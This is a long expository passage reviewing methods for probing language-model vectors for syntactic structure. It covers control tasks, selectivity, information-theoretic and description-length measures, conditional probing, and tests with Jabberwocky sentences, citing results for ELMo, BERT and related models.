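Hewitt and Liang tried five ways of restricting a probe. Making it smaller worked best for tags. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the MLP's control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6% while its tagging accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, which raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Limiting the linear probe's matrix to rank 10 raised its selectivity to 33.0. For edges, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points.

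Training on fewer sentences helped with tags but seriously reduced accuracy on edges. Stopping training early made little difference for tags but helped the MLPs somewhat on edges. Dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers to zero at each training step, was the most popular method at the time and the least reliable. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the tagging MLP's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1.

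The failure of dropout makes sense because dropout is normally used to prevent overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. Memorizing word types does not cause that problem, because the same words recur in the test sentences. A method can therefore prevent overfitting without stopping the probe from memorizing.

The bilinear probe is an exception, as the same rate of dropout raised its selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 and its accuracy from 89.0% to 90.4%. For that probe, Hewitt and Liang picked a weight decay of 0.01 by hand, which gave a selectivity of 7.9 and an accuracy of 91.0%. Compared with dropout, this setting gave up 8.8 points of selectivity to gain 0.6 points of accuracy. There is no rule for how much accuracy to give up for selectivity, so two careful researchers could report very different numbers for the same kind of probe.

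A restricted probe may also miss structure that a simple function can't extract. After tuning, the most accurate probe for predicting edges was an MLP with two hidden layers, at 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang conclude that some of ELMo's information about trees is not available to a bilinear function. The evidence is thin, because that MLP's selectivity was only 3.0 and the tuned MLP with one hidden layer did slightly worse than the bilinear probe. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still compromises, using one hidden layer of 50 units and citing both the risk of memorization and the risk of missing non-linear features.

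### Which layer of ELMo is better?

Selectivity can reverse a comparison between layers. Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second, which suggests that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang compared the layers by selectivity and added a baseline of an untrained LSTM layer on top of ELMo's context-free vectors, similar to the one Hewitt and Manning used for the structural probe.

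| Vectors | Tags, linear: accuracy (%) | Selectivity | Edges, bilinear: accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM layer | 96.3 | 20.6 | 79.9 | −4.3 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 6.7 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 6.2 |

In part-of-speech tagging, layer 1 is 0.6 points more accurate than layer 2 but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that a probe can identify the word more easily from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that knowing the word helps with tagging. The first claim is supported by Kunz and Kuhlmann's classifiers, which identified 81% of words from layer 1 and 73% from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang say their result reopens the question of which layer is better but does not settle it.

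An MLP probe tags with nearly the same accuracy from the untrained layer (97.1%) as from layer 2 (97.0%), but its selectivity is only 1.6 on the untrained layer, compared with 8.8 on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang infer that a probe on layer 2 relies less on word identity and so must rely on properties that emerged in training.

The results for edges show no clear reversal. Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 is more selective for all their probes, but in their table the bilinear probe is slightly less selective on layer 2 than on layer 1, and 5 points less accurate. The argument for preferring layer 2 for parts of speech therefore does not extend to trees, at least for the simpler probe.

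### A rule learned from context

A probe can also learn the task without memorizing a label for each word type. Suppose a language model has learned nothing, and its vector for each word records only the words before and after it. A linear probe can still learn from the treebank that a word between "the" and "was" is probably a noun. This rule works for words the probe has never seen, so tagging accuracy will be well above chance. The probe will do badly on the control task, because a word's random tag has almost nothing to do with its neighbours. Selectivity will therefore be high, even though the rule came entirely from the annotations.

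Hewitt and Liang's error analysis contains a mild case of this. Their MLP often tagged singular proper nouns ending in *-s*, such as "Operations" in a company name, as plural proper nouns. They suspect that it combined one sign that the word is plural with another that it is a name. If so, the probe built its own rule (here a wrong one) from separate features rather than memorizing individual words.

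Kunz and Kuhlmann say that a probing study should have to reject the context-only hypothesis, which holds that the probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words. They argue that control tasks cannot reject it, because these tasks use random answers and so test only the probe's capacity to memorize. They also find that neighbouring words can be identified better from BERT's vectors than from ELMo's, and ask whether that is why BERT does better on syntax probes.

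Zhang and Bowman had already found some evidence against the hypothesis in its simplest form. They trained classifiers to identify neighbouring words from the vectors of several LSTMs, and the untrained LSTM did better than every trained one. On tagging, their trained language models did better than the untrained LSTM. If tagging accuracy depended only on how well the neighbouring words could be identified from the vectors, the untrained LSTM should have done better on tagging too.

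Kunz and Kuhlmann reply that trained vectors might compress the context more usefully and still have no linguistic structure. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to reject. A compression that keeps the grammatical class of each neighbour and drops the rest is already close to what linguists would call structure. Kunz and Kuhlmann describe a continuum between vectors with nothing useful in them and vectors with an explicit linguistic analysis, and say there is no satisfactory answer to which side a model falls on. They prefer to interpret a probing result as showing that the vectors contain features that are more or less helpful for learning the task, which is a modest interpretation but fits what a fitted probe measures.

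### Untrained networks and small amounts of data

Zhang and Bowman compared a trained bidirectional language model with an untrained LSTM, varying how much of the treebank they used to train the probe. The probe, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, predicted part-of-speech tags and supertags. The 1,327 supertags specify what each word combines with on its left and right, and a sentence's supertags nearly determine its parse.

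| Task | Training sentences used | Most frequent label for each word (%) | Untrained LSTM (%) | Trained LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | all | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Tags | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Tags | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | all | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

The trained LSTM beats the untrained one on tagging by only 3 points when the probe gets all the data, but by 20 points when it gets 1%, about 400 sentences. According to Zhang and Bowman, the untrained LSTM's vectors encode the neighbouring words, so a probe with enough examples can memorize which combinations of words go with which tags. With few examples it can't, and it falls below the baseline that ignores context. With trained vectors, cutting the data to 1% lowers the probe's accuracy by only about 2 points, because the vectors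 already encode much of what it would otherwise have to learn.

These experiments and control tasks address the same worry, but each changes something different. The untrained-model baseline replaces the vectors and keeps the linguistic task, so it measures what training added. A control task keeps the vectors and replaces the answers, so it measures how much the probe can memorize from those vectors. Cutting the training data leaves the vectors and task alone and limits how much the probe can learn from the annotations. The result of one test does not predict the result of another; in Hewitt and Liang's comparison on edge prediction, for example, the untrained layer under ELMo has the lowest linguistic accuracy but the highest control accuracy, about 84%.

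Of the three, only limiting the data makes it harder for the probe to learn general rules as well as to memorize words, because it needs examples for both. But nobody knows where to set the limit. Kunz and Kuhlmann looked in learning theory for a lower bound on the number of examples that a probing task requires and did not find one. They also report that their most restricted probes often did no better than probes on context-free vectors, and that results varied a lot between runs. Instead of picking one amount of data, a researcher can look at how the probe's performance changes as the amount grows, as measures based on description length do.

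### Controls for whole trees

The structural probe predicts distances between all pairs of words, and Hewitt and Liang's edge control does not provide such distances. They note that their control tasks do not define trees. In the example above, "chef" and "to" are each their own head. This is not a problem for their edge probes, which predict each head separately, but the structural probe needs a tree from which to measure distances.

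There is still some reason to suspect that the structural probe can memorize, because it is closely related to the bilinear probe. Written out, its squared distance is

‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² = ‖*Bh*ᵢ‖² + ‖*Bh*ⱼ‖² − 2*h*ⱼᵀ*B*ᵀ*Bh*ᵢ

and the last term is the bilinear score with *A* = *B*ᵀ*B*, apart from the factor of −2. But the structural probe is more constrained. Its distances are the same in both directions, and every word is at distance 0 from itself. The bilinear probe's selectivity of 6.6 therefore can't simply carry over, and neither can the general finding that simple probes are selective. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, cite Hewitt and Liang for the high selectivity of linear and bilinear probes before fitting structural probes to 32 models. The evidence for that is much better for tags than for trees.

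As a control, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, generated a random tree for each sentence in an English treebank and trained the probe on BERT-large to predict distances in those trees. A random tree can't be predicted for a new sentence, so they scored the control on the training sentences, using the same rank correlation (DSpr) as Hewitt and Manning. The structural probe's correlation was 0.24 for the random trees, compared with 0.84 for real trees on unseen sentences.

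They also tested an orthogonal probe, a modified version of the structural probe. Any matrix *B* is equivalent to a rotation, a scaling of each coordinate, and a second rotation. The second rotation doesn't change distances, so the orthogonal probe learns only the first rotation and the scaling. It can express the same distances as the structural probe, but it trains differently. One advantage is that several tasks can share the rotation and differ only in the scaling.

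| Probe | Real distances, unseen sentences | Random distances, training sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | 0.843 | 0.242 | 0.601 |
| Orthogonal probe | 0.842 | 0.220 | 0.622 |
| Orthogonal probe, all tasks trained together | 0.832 | 0.208 | 0.624 |

Limisiewicz and Mareček report a larger improvement in selectivity, from 0.673 to 0.726. These figures average over syntax, word meaning and word position, and over depths as well as distances. For syntactic distances alone, the gain is about 0.02. They also found that a penalty that pushes the scaling of most coordinates to zero reduced the fit to random trees. At a medium setting, the correlation for random distances fell from 0.22 to 0.16, but the correlation for real distances fell by the same amount, from 0.84 to 0.78.

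The low score on random trees shows that one matrix can't come close to fitting arbitrary trees on thousands of sentences at once, although it can fit any tree on a single short sentence. It is less clear why the correlation is above zero. Limisiewicz and Mareček suggest that the probe learns basic properties of trees, such as that two words both at distance 1 from a third must be at distance 2 from each other. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because the rule doesn't determine which words are close together. Scoring the probe on new sentences with new random trees would help to explain the correlation. If the probe had only memorized trees, the correlation would be about zero, and anything higher would have to come from regularities that all the random trees share.

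This control also tests a different kind of memorization from Hewitt and Liang's. Each random tree belongs to one sentence, so the probe would have to memorize whole sentences, which can't explain a good score on new test sentences. Hewitt and Liang's control tests memorization of word types, which can explain a good score because the same words recur in the test set.

A closer match would need random distances that depend only on the word types. These could be made by adapting another of Limisiewicz and Mareček's tasks, in which they trained probes to predict distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general concepts to specific ones. The structural probe reached a correlation of 0.82. Shuffling the words among the positions in that tree would make the distances random, while keeping them fixed for each pair of word types and consistent with a tree. The match would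 be imperfect, because the path between two words would usually run through words that are not in the sentence, and a repeated word would be at distance 0 from itself. But the score would show how much of a random tree over the vocabulary a linear map can memorize, and how much of the 0.82 might be memorized too.

Phrase structure raises a related difficulty. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) trained a linear probe to take two words' vectors and predict the type of the smallest phrase that contains both words, such as a noun phrase. They adapted the control task to pairs of words, which are much harder to memorize than single words. A vocabulary of 10,000 types has 100 million ordered pairs, and their probe trained on 100,000 examples. Most pairs in a new sentence will be new to the probe, so it can't score well on the control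 task. High selectivity is therefore almost guaranteed and not very informative. Their comparison with a BERT whose layers have random weights is more useful. When they rebuilt whole phrase trees from linear probes, the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of annotated phrases found, was 82.6% for RoBERTa and 51.4% for the random baseline.

Agarwal and colleagues use another kind of control to find out whether some models have better vectors in general and so do better with any probe. For words in a sentence that have the same part of speech, their control probe predicts the distance between the words' vectors in GloVe, an older set of static vectors. As in a control task, the answer depends only on the word types. Unlike the random answers in a control task, though, GloVe distances reflect meaning, which language models also learn, so a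 high score would not show that the probe memorizes. To check that the control ignores context, they took 500 words, each in ten different sentences, and found that the probe mapped each word to nearly identical vectors across sentences.

They also try to weaken the influence of word identity on the syntactic probes directly, by subtracting each word's context-free vector from its contextual one before fitting a probe to a layer. This probably removes only part of the information about word identity, because what each layer adds to a word's vector depends on the word as well as its context.

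The best evidence of how much memorizing word types helps the structural probe may come from the real parsing task. A probe trained on ELMo's context-free vectors can learn only what is associated with each word type. The structural probe recovered 26.8% of edges from these vectors, compared with 77.0% from the first contextual layer. This comparison slightly understates what memorization can achieve, because a probe that also had word positions would do better.

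Vigneaux and colleagues provide a second comparison of this sort. They included a RoBERTa trained on shuffled sentences to see how much of their results came from information about which words occur together, and found that none did. That model's vectors should still identify words, so if memorized word types explained the other models' results, at least some of those results should have appeared here too.

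Rules the probe learns from context are harder to exclude. The structural probe recovered 59.8% of edges from the untrained LSTM layer, which only mixes neighbouring words, and some of the 77.0% it recovered from trained ELMo could come from the same source. Training accounts for the 17-point difference, but that difference may reflect syntax or anything else in the trained vectors that helps predict a tree.

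## Amount of information and ease of extraction

Control tasks encourage researchers to prefer probes that cannot memorize much. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued instead that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, whatever its size, and that even a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the language model itself.

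### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

The argument treats probing as measuring how much a word's vector reduces uncertainty about its label. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a word can have any of four tags with equal probability, the entropy of the tag, H(*T*), is 2 bits. If the vector *R* always narrows the choice to two equally likely tags, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, which is the conditional entropy H(*T* | *R*). Mutual information is the difference:

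I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

In the example, the mutual information is 1 bit. For real text, nobody can compute H(*T* | *R*) directly, because the true probability of each tag given each vector is unknown. A probe's cross-entropy estimates it. This is the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the probe assigns to the correct tag. Over all text, this average cannot be lower than H(*T* | *R*), so H(*T*) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information. In the example, where H(*T*) is 2 bits, a probe with a cross-entropy of 1.4 bits gives a bound of 0.6 bits, and one with 1.1 bits gives 0.9. The second bound is closer to the true value of 1 bit, regardless of how many parameters the probe has.

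On this view, a probe learning the task is no different from the vectors encoding the structure. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a probe should be penalized for memorizing, since knowing a language includes knowing its words. They replace control tasks with control functions, which remove information from the vector, for example by keeping only the word's identity. The gain is the structure's mutual information with the full vector minus its mutual information with the reduced one.

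The other half of the argument uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about another variable. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence *S*, so the vectors hold no more information about the tree than *S* does. If no two sentences have the same vectors, some function can turn the vectors back into the sentence, so *S* holds no more information about the tree than the vectors do, and the two amounts are equal. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much information sentences carry about their trees, which depends on the language and its annotation.

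### Testing the premises

The equality depends on the encoding losing no information about the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues assume this because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to have exactly the same vector. They set aside that computers round numbers. Even with rounding, a vector of 768 numbers at 32 bits each can hold 24,576 bits, while 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 need only about 300.

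*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions on the architecture, a left-to-right Transformer with randomly drawn weights gives any two different texts different vectors at their last token, with probability one. Training by gradient descent preserves this property, which having room for distinct vectors does not guarantee. The researchers also compared 100,000 texts in about 5 billion pairs and found no two with the same vector in any model or layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. The researchers also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from one layer of GPT-2 Small without an error.

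The proof does not cover BERT or ELMo. Because a vector in a left-to-right model contains nothing about later words, the equality holds only for the vectors of the whole sentence taken together. The premise looks sound within those limits.

But the theorem also covers a Transformer with random weights. Trained and untrained networks therefore have the same total information about the tree, so mutual information cannot measure what training added. This makes it a poor measure for comparing models, even if every step of the argument is correct.

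The best probe also gives the tightest bound, but even that bound can be loose. Pimentel and colleagues probed multilingual BERT in 11 languages, picking the best of 50 deep networks for each estimate. Their main control was fastText, a set of static word vectors. The table gives results for two of the languages, in bits per word.

| Task | Language | H(*T*) | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Estimated gain |
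|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Tags | Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Relation labels | English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Relation labels | Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

The true gain cannot be negative, because a BERT vector identifies its word and so contains everything the fastText vector does. The estimated gain can be negative because it is calculated from two probes, each with its own error. For Turkish tags, the BERT probe must have fallen short of the best possible one by at least 0.13 bits per word. The estimated gain was positive in only five of the 11 languages for tags, but in all 11 for relation labels. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to limited training data. The BERT probe's shortfall also suggests that some information is hard to extract.

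Selectivity and gain are also more alike than the dispute suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) derives nearly the same error for both when both use cross-entropy, and predicts that they will favour the same probes. In its experiments on three languages, the rank correlation between selectivity measured by accuracy and gain measured in bits was only 0.09 to 0.16. The correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion was about as low, so choosing between accuracy and cross-entropy may matter as much as choosing between selectivity and gain.

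### The reply: extraction takes work

The remaining premise is that probing should measure mutual information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reject it in *Conditional probing* with the example of an encrypted document. The encrypted and readable versions have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information doesn't account for the work needed to extract it, including breaking the cipher. The readable version is still more useful. Similarly, BERT may make the information in a sentence easier to extract without adding any.

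Pimentel and colleagues had acknowledged this interpretation in 2020. They wrote that probe size was too crude a definition of ease of extraction and that future work should define it rigorously. *Pareto Probing* (2020) still uses size or another measure of complexity, but plots accuracy across a range of complexities instead of fixing one. It compares models by their frontiers, which consist of the probes for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Hewitt and Manning's curve of parsing accuracy against the number of rows in *B* is close to such a plot. It shows more than a single score, but the analyst has to choose rows as the measure of complexity and decide how far to extend the range.

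### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Suppose Alice has the vectors and labels of 16 words, Bob has only the vectors, and there are four possible labels. Without a probe, each label takes 2 bits, so all 16 take 32 bits. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of *p*, that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, so accurate predictions shorten the message. However, Bob needs the same probe to decode the message, and sending the probe's weights would also take bits.

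Online coding avoids sending the weights. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the form of the probe, its starting weights and the training procedure, and then proceed in blocks:

1. Alice sends the first two labels at 2 bits each.
2. Both train the probe on those two labels, so they have identical probes.
3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next two labels.
4. Both retrain on all four labels, Alice encodes the next four, and so on.

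In the table, one probe reads the vectors of model A and the other reads those of model B. The probabilities are invented and rounded.

| Labels sent | Labels available for training | Probability of correct label, A | Bits, A | Probability of correct label, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 25% | 4 | 25% | 4 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 50% | 2 | 25% | 4 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 71% | 2 | 25% | 8 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 84% | 2 | 50% | 8 |
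| Total | | | 10 | | 24 |

Suppose that after training on all 16 labels, both probes label 90% of new words correctly. Their accuracy is equal, but the code length is 10 bits for A and 24 bits for B, because the probe on A's vectors predicts well after a few examples, while the probe on B's vectors needs eight before it does better than guessing.

Voita and Titov used the same procedure with 11 blocks, the first covering 0.1% of the data. They also tried variational coding, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and uses fewer bits for a weight whose exact value matters little. The two methods gave largely consistent results. Here are the online coding results for part-of-speech tags on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

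| Vectors | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, control tags (%) | Code, real tags (kilobits) | Code, control tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

The probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones when it is given the context-free vectors, but the code for the random tags is much longer. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe settings. The real tags had the shorter code in all ten, even though the probe was more accurate on the random tags in eight. This is good evidence that code length depends less than accuracy does on the details of the probe.

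ELMo's layer 1 has the shorter code for real tags. But if we subtract the length of the real code from that of the control code, by analogy with selectivity, layer 2 comes out ahead, by 602 kilobits to 419. So which layer is better for tags depends on whether we measure how easy the tags are to learn or how much easier they are to learn than random ones.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that keeps the trained context-free vectors but has random weights in the layers above them. When the task was to label the relation between two linked words, accuracy was 94.0% on the trained first layer and 90.3% on the random one. The code lengths were 74 and 106 kilobits, compared with 175 for the context-free vectors. They write that the random model gains at most half as much from context. This is true of their compression ratios, but in kilobits context saves 101 with trained weights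 and 69 with random ones, so about two thirds of the saving doesn't depend on training the contextual layers.

None of these experiments involves finding whole trees. To compute a code length for the structural probe, an analyst would first have to turn its distances into probabilities, for example by making a tree's probability fall exponentially with its total length under *B*. Ignoring direction, there are 11⁹, or about 2.4 billion, possible trees on 11 words, so sending one without a probe takes about 31 bits. The code length would show how quickly the probe improves on that as it trains on more of the treebank, which UUAS measured only at the end of training cannot show. The analyst would still choose the form of the probe, the formula for probabilities and the blocks.

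Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that the size of the treebank also matters. Suppose both probes in the example need 0.1 bits per label after the first 16 labels. After 10,000 more labels, their totals are 1,010 and 1,024 bits, and the large relative difference between them has almost vanished. Whitney and colleagues propose surplus description length, which counts only the bits above a target loss. This measure depends much less on dataset size, but the analyst has to choose the target.

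### Usable information and conditional probing

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) builds the limit on extraction into the definition of information. The analyst first chooses a family of functions *V*, such as all linear probes. The *V*-entropy H*ᵥ*(*Y* | *R*) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any function in *V* can reach when predicting a property *Y* from the vectors *R*, and H*ᵥ*(*Y*) is the lowest it can reach without them. Usable information is the difference:

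I*ᵥ*(*R* → *Y*) = H*ᵥ*(*Y*) − H*ᵥ*(*Y* | *R*)

If *V* contains every function, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can increase usable information. Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and the second marks the verb the same way. If all four combinations are equally common, the mutual information between the vector and agreement is 1 bit, because the vector fully determines whether the subject and verb agree. But the usable information for a linear probe is 0. The probe cannot do better than guessing, because neither number alone is informative about agreement and no weighted sum of the two separates agreement from disagreement. If a later layer appends the product of the two numbers, which is +1 exactly when the subject and verb agree, the usable information rises to 1 bit. *Data Checklist*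 (2024) explains that this does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the new feature only makes existing information easier to use.

Under this definition, restricting a probe means hypothesizing about how the model encodes a property. Hewitt and colleagues give the structural probe as an example. A simple probe's failure is then evidence about the form of the encoding.

Conditional probing addresses a flaw in the usual way of subtracting a baseline. If vectors encoded a word's tag only for ambiguous words, a probe on them would do worse than a probe on the baseline of context-free vectors, since most words are unambiguous. The difference would be negative even though the vectors contain information the baseline lacks. Hewitt and colleagues therefore train one probe on the baseline joined to the vectors and another on the baseline joined to zeros, so that the difference in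 performance measures only what the vectors add.

The probes were linear, and the baseline was ELMo's context-free vectors. For fine-grained English tags, ordinary subtraction gives 0.20 bits for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2, while conditional probing gives 0.21 and 0.20. Most of layer 1's lead on tags therefore came from information about the word itself, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected, though layer 1 still leads slightly. For a word's relation to its head, the figures are 1.00 and 0.87, so layer 1 keeps a clear lead. In RoBERTa, the information about tags that context adds also persists into much deeper layers than ordinary subtraction suggests.

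The method could help explain the 17-point UUAS gap between trained ELMo and the untrained LSTM layer. One structural probe could take the trained and untrained vectors concatenated, and a second could take the untrained vectors concatenated with zeros. The difference between their scores would show how much the trained vectors add beyond what the probe can extract from the untrained mixture of neighbouring words, but not whether that addition is syntax. The analyst also has to choose the baseline and the family of functions. Usable information assumes the best function in that family, whereas a real probe has to learn its matrix from a limited treebank.

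### Probing as inductive bias

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) soon revised the argument they had made with others in 2020. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, they concede that it described only what happens with unlimited data. They replace mutual information with Bayesian mutual information, which measures how much the vectors reduce the uncertainty of a learner that has stated prior beliefs and has seen a given number of labelled examples. Processing the vectors can increase this quantity, and it can be negative if the vectors mislead the learner. As the amount of data grows, it approaches mutual information if the learner's family of probes includes the true distribution, and usable information if not.

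The amount of information can be reported as a curve over dataset sizes. For relation labels in English, vectors from BERT and its relatives gave negative information with very few examples, while fastText gave positive information. A probe can overfit a handful of examples when the vectors are high-dimensional. For the structural probe, the curve would show how many annotated trees *B* needs before it beats a fixed baseline, but its shape would depend on the prior and the family of probes.

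Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, also start from a prior, and ask how well a set of vectors and a probe together suit a task. They measure this with the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of the correct labels averaged over the probe's possible weights, with weights that are more probable under the prior counting for more. Suppose four words each have one of two tags, which allows 16 labellings. If a rigid probe's prior spreads its probability evenly over two labellings, including the correct one, its evidence is 1/2. A flexible probe that spreads it evenly over all 16 has evidence of 1/16. If the correct labelling is not among the rigid probe's two, its evidence is 0. The evidence is therefore lower when a probe is more flexible than the task requires, and also when it is too rigid to fit the correct labels. The evidence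 is closely related to description length, because its negative base-2 logarithm is a code length. Evidence of 1/2 gives 1 bit, and evidence of 1/16 gives 4 bits.

Immer and colleagues choose the probe with the most evidence separately for each set of vectors, so different models can have different probes. They tried linear probes and networks with one or two hidden layers on 28 tasks. For individual words and for relations between linked words, a linear probe seldom had the most evidence, except on random vectors. BERT had more evidence than fastText for relation labels in all six languages, but fastText did better on every word-level task in Turkish. They also found that linear probes can overfit, so a linear probe is not necessarily simple.

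Random vectors never had more evidence than trained ones. This test is weaker than it sounds because the random vectors were fresh noise for each word, a much easier baseline to beat than an untrained network.

An analyst could use the evidence to choose the structural probe's number of rows and strength of regularization, and to compare the linear map with the kernel or hyperbolic versions. As with description length, the probe would first have to assign probabilities to trees. The analyst would also have to choose the set of candidate probes and a prior for each, and these choices can change which model ranks higher.

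### Work of 2025 and 2026

The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues gives the premise that the encodings are lossless much better support than it had in 2020. They write that missing information is not the reason a probe fails. This supports measuring ease of extraction, because any difference in probe results between two lossless encodings must come from how hard the information is to extract.

Some recent papers assume this distinction. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats information content and ease of extraction as different things, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly non-linear encoding can have high total information but low usable information. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier criticisms of probe accuracy as a reason to adopt information-theoretic measures. However, *Do We Really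 Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) still uses the earlier definition, describing training a probe as estimating mutual information.

*From Representation to Readout* (2026) studies how language models retain traces of their training texts. At each layer, it compares a fitted linear probe with the model's own output layer, which turns vectors into word probabilities. The output layer needs no further fitting, which removes one of the analyst's choices. Where the fitted probe predicts the next word better, the vectors contain information that the model's output does not yet reflect. Language models have no output layer for parse trees, so this comparison cannot be applied directly to the structural probe.

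## Syntax or something correlated with it

A probe that cannot memorize words and needs few annotated sentences may still rely on something other than grammar. In "The chef ate the soup", a probe could link both nouns to the verb from their meanings alone, because chefs eat and soup gets eaten. It could also find many correct links by joining nearby words. Control tasks do not expose these shortcuts, because their answers are random and neither meaning nor closeness helps predict them.

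If a linear map recovers the tree, the tree is extractable, whatever features of the vectors the map uses. The claim that the probe isolates syntax is stronger, because it implies that the probe would still find the tree in sentences where meaning and closeness between words gave no help or pointed to the wrong words.

### Sentences without meaning

Linguists have long separated grammar from meaning with sentences like Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, applied the idea to probes. They took the test sentences of an English treebank in the Universal Dependencies scheme and replaced words at random with pseudowords, which look like English but mean nothing. "The chefs cook the soup" might become "The proons glisk the drabe". Each pseudoword has the ending its role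 requires, and words such as "the" and "to" stay, so the annotated tree is still correct. They called the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem. Some meaning survives, because they did not replace past-tense verbs.

They trained two probes, the structural probe and the 2020 parser of Hall Maudslay and colleagues, on 9,444 ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions of 1,398 sentences. They scored the structural probe by DSpr and the parser by UUAS. The models were the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

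Two of the baselines, the chain and the majority tree, ignore the words and so score the same on both versions. The majority tree baseline takes all training sentences of a given length and builds a tree from the pairs of positions that the annotators linked most often. A third baseline probes fastText's static word vectors joined to BERT's position vectors.

Every model did worse on the Jabberwocky sentences. The parser's UUAS fell by 15.4 points on average but stayed above the baselines, and BERT still led the static vectors by 20.4 points. With the structural probe, BERT's lead over the majority tree shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the chain's 0.584.

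Hall Maudslay and Cotterell report the structural probe's losses as 53% and 77% reductions in the lead. These percentages are large partly because the leads were already small. DSpr itself fell by 0.041 and 0.057.

The experiment also removes some grammatical information along with meaning. The vector of an ordinary verb can carry information such as whether the verb takes an object, which a pseudoword doesn't have. Another problem is that models usually split unfamiliar words into pieces, and the researchers used only the vector of the first piece, whereas Hewitt and Manning averaged the vectors of all the pieces. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its vector for the first piece of "proons" can't reflect a plural ending in a later piece. This may partly explain why GPT-2 did worst.

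Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say the drop may come from the probes, so they draw no conclusion about the models. A fair test of the models, they say, would also train the probes on Jabberwocky sentences, but they had too few pseudowords to do this. They do conclude that, since existing probes use cues from meaning, nobody should cite them in support of claims about syntax.

The results undermine the claim that the probes isolate syntax, but BERT's 20-point lead on sentences with little meaning left is evidence that a linear map can extract structure that neither word position nor static word vectors provide. The evidence is weaker for GPT-2 and the structural probe, because it shows extractable trees only in ordinary text.

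They also object that undirected trees without labels are a much simplified version of syntax, and this would hold even if a probe did perfectly on nonsense. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, compared with just over a billion if each edge has a direction and one of the 36 relation labels they count in Universal Dependencies. Some of the 125 are far more common than others, so always guessing the most common one, without looking at the words, does fairly well.

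Diego-Simón and colleagues offer some evidence that meaning matters less than the Jabberwocky results suggest. They measured each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it in context, and found that it had little effect on whether the probe recovered the word's links. They therefore expect probes to work better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deeply nested ones. But a surprising word is still familiar to the model, and its vector reflects its usual meaning and grammatical behaviour. The finding therefore applies more naturally to nonsense made of real words, such as "Colourless green ideas", than to sentences with invented words, such as "The proons glisk the drabe".

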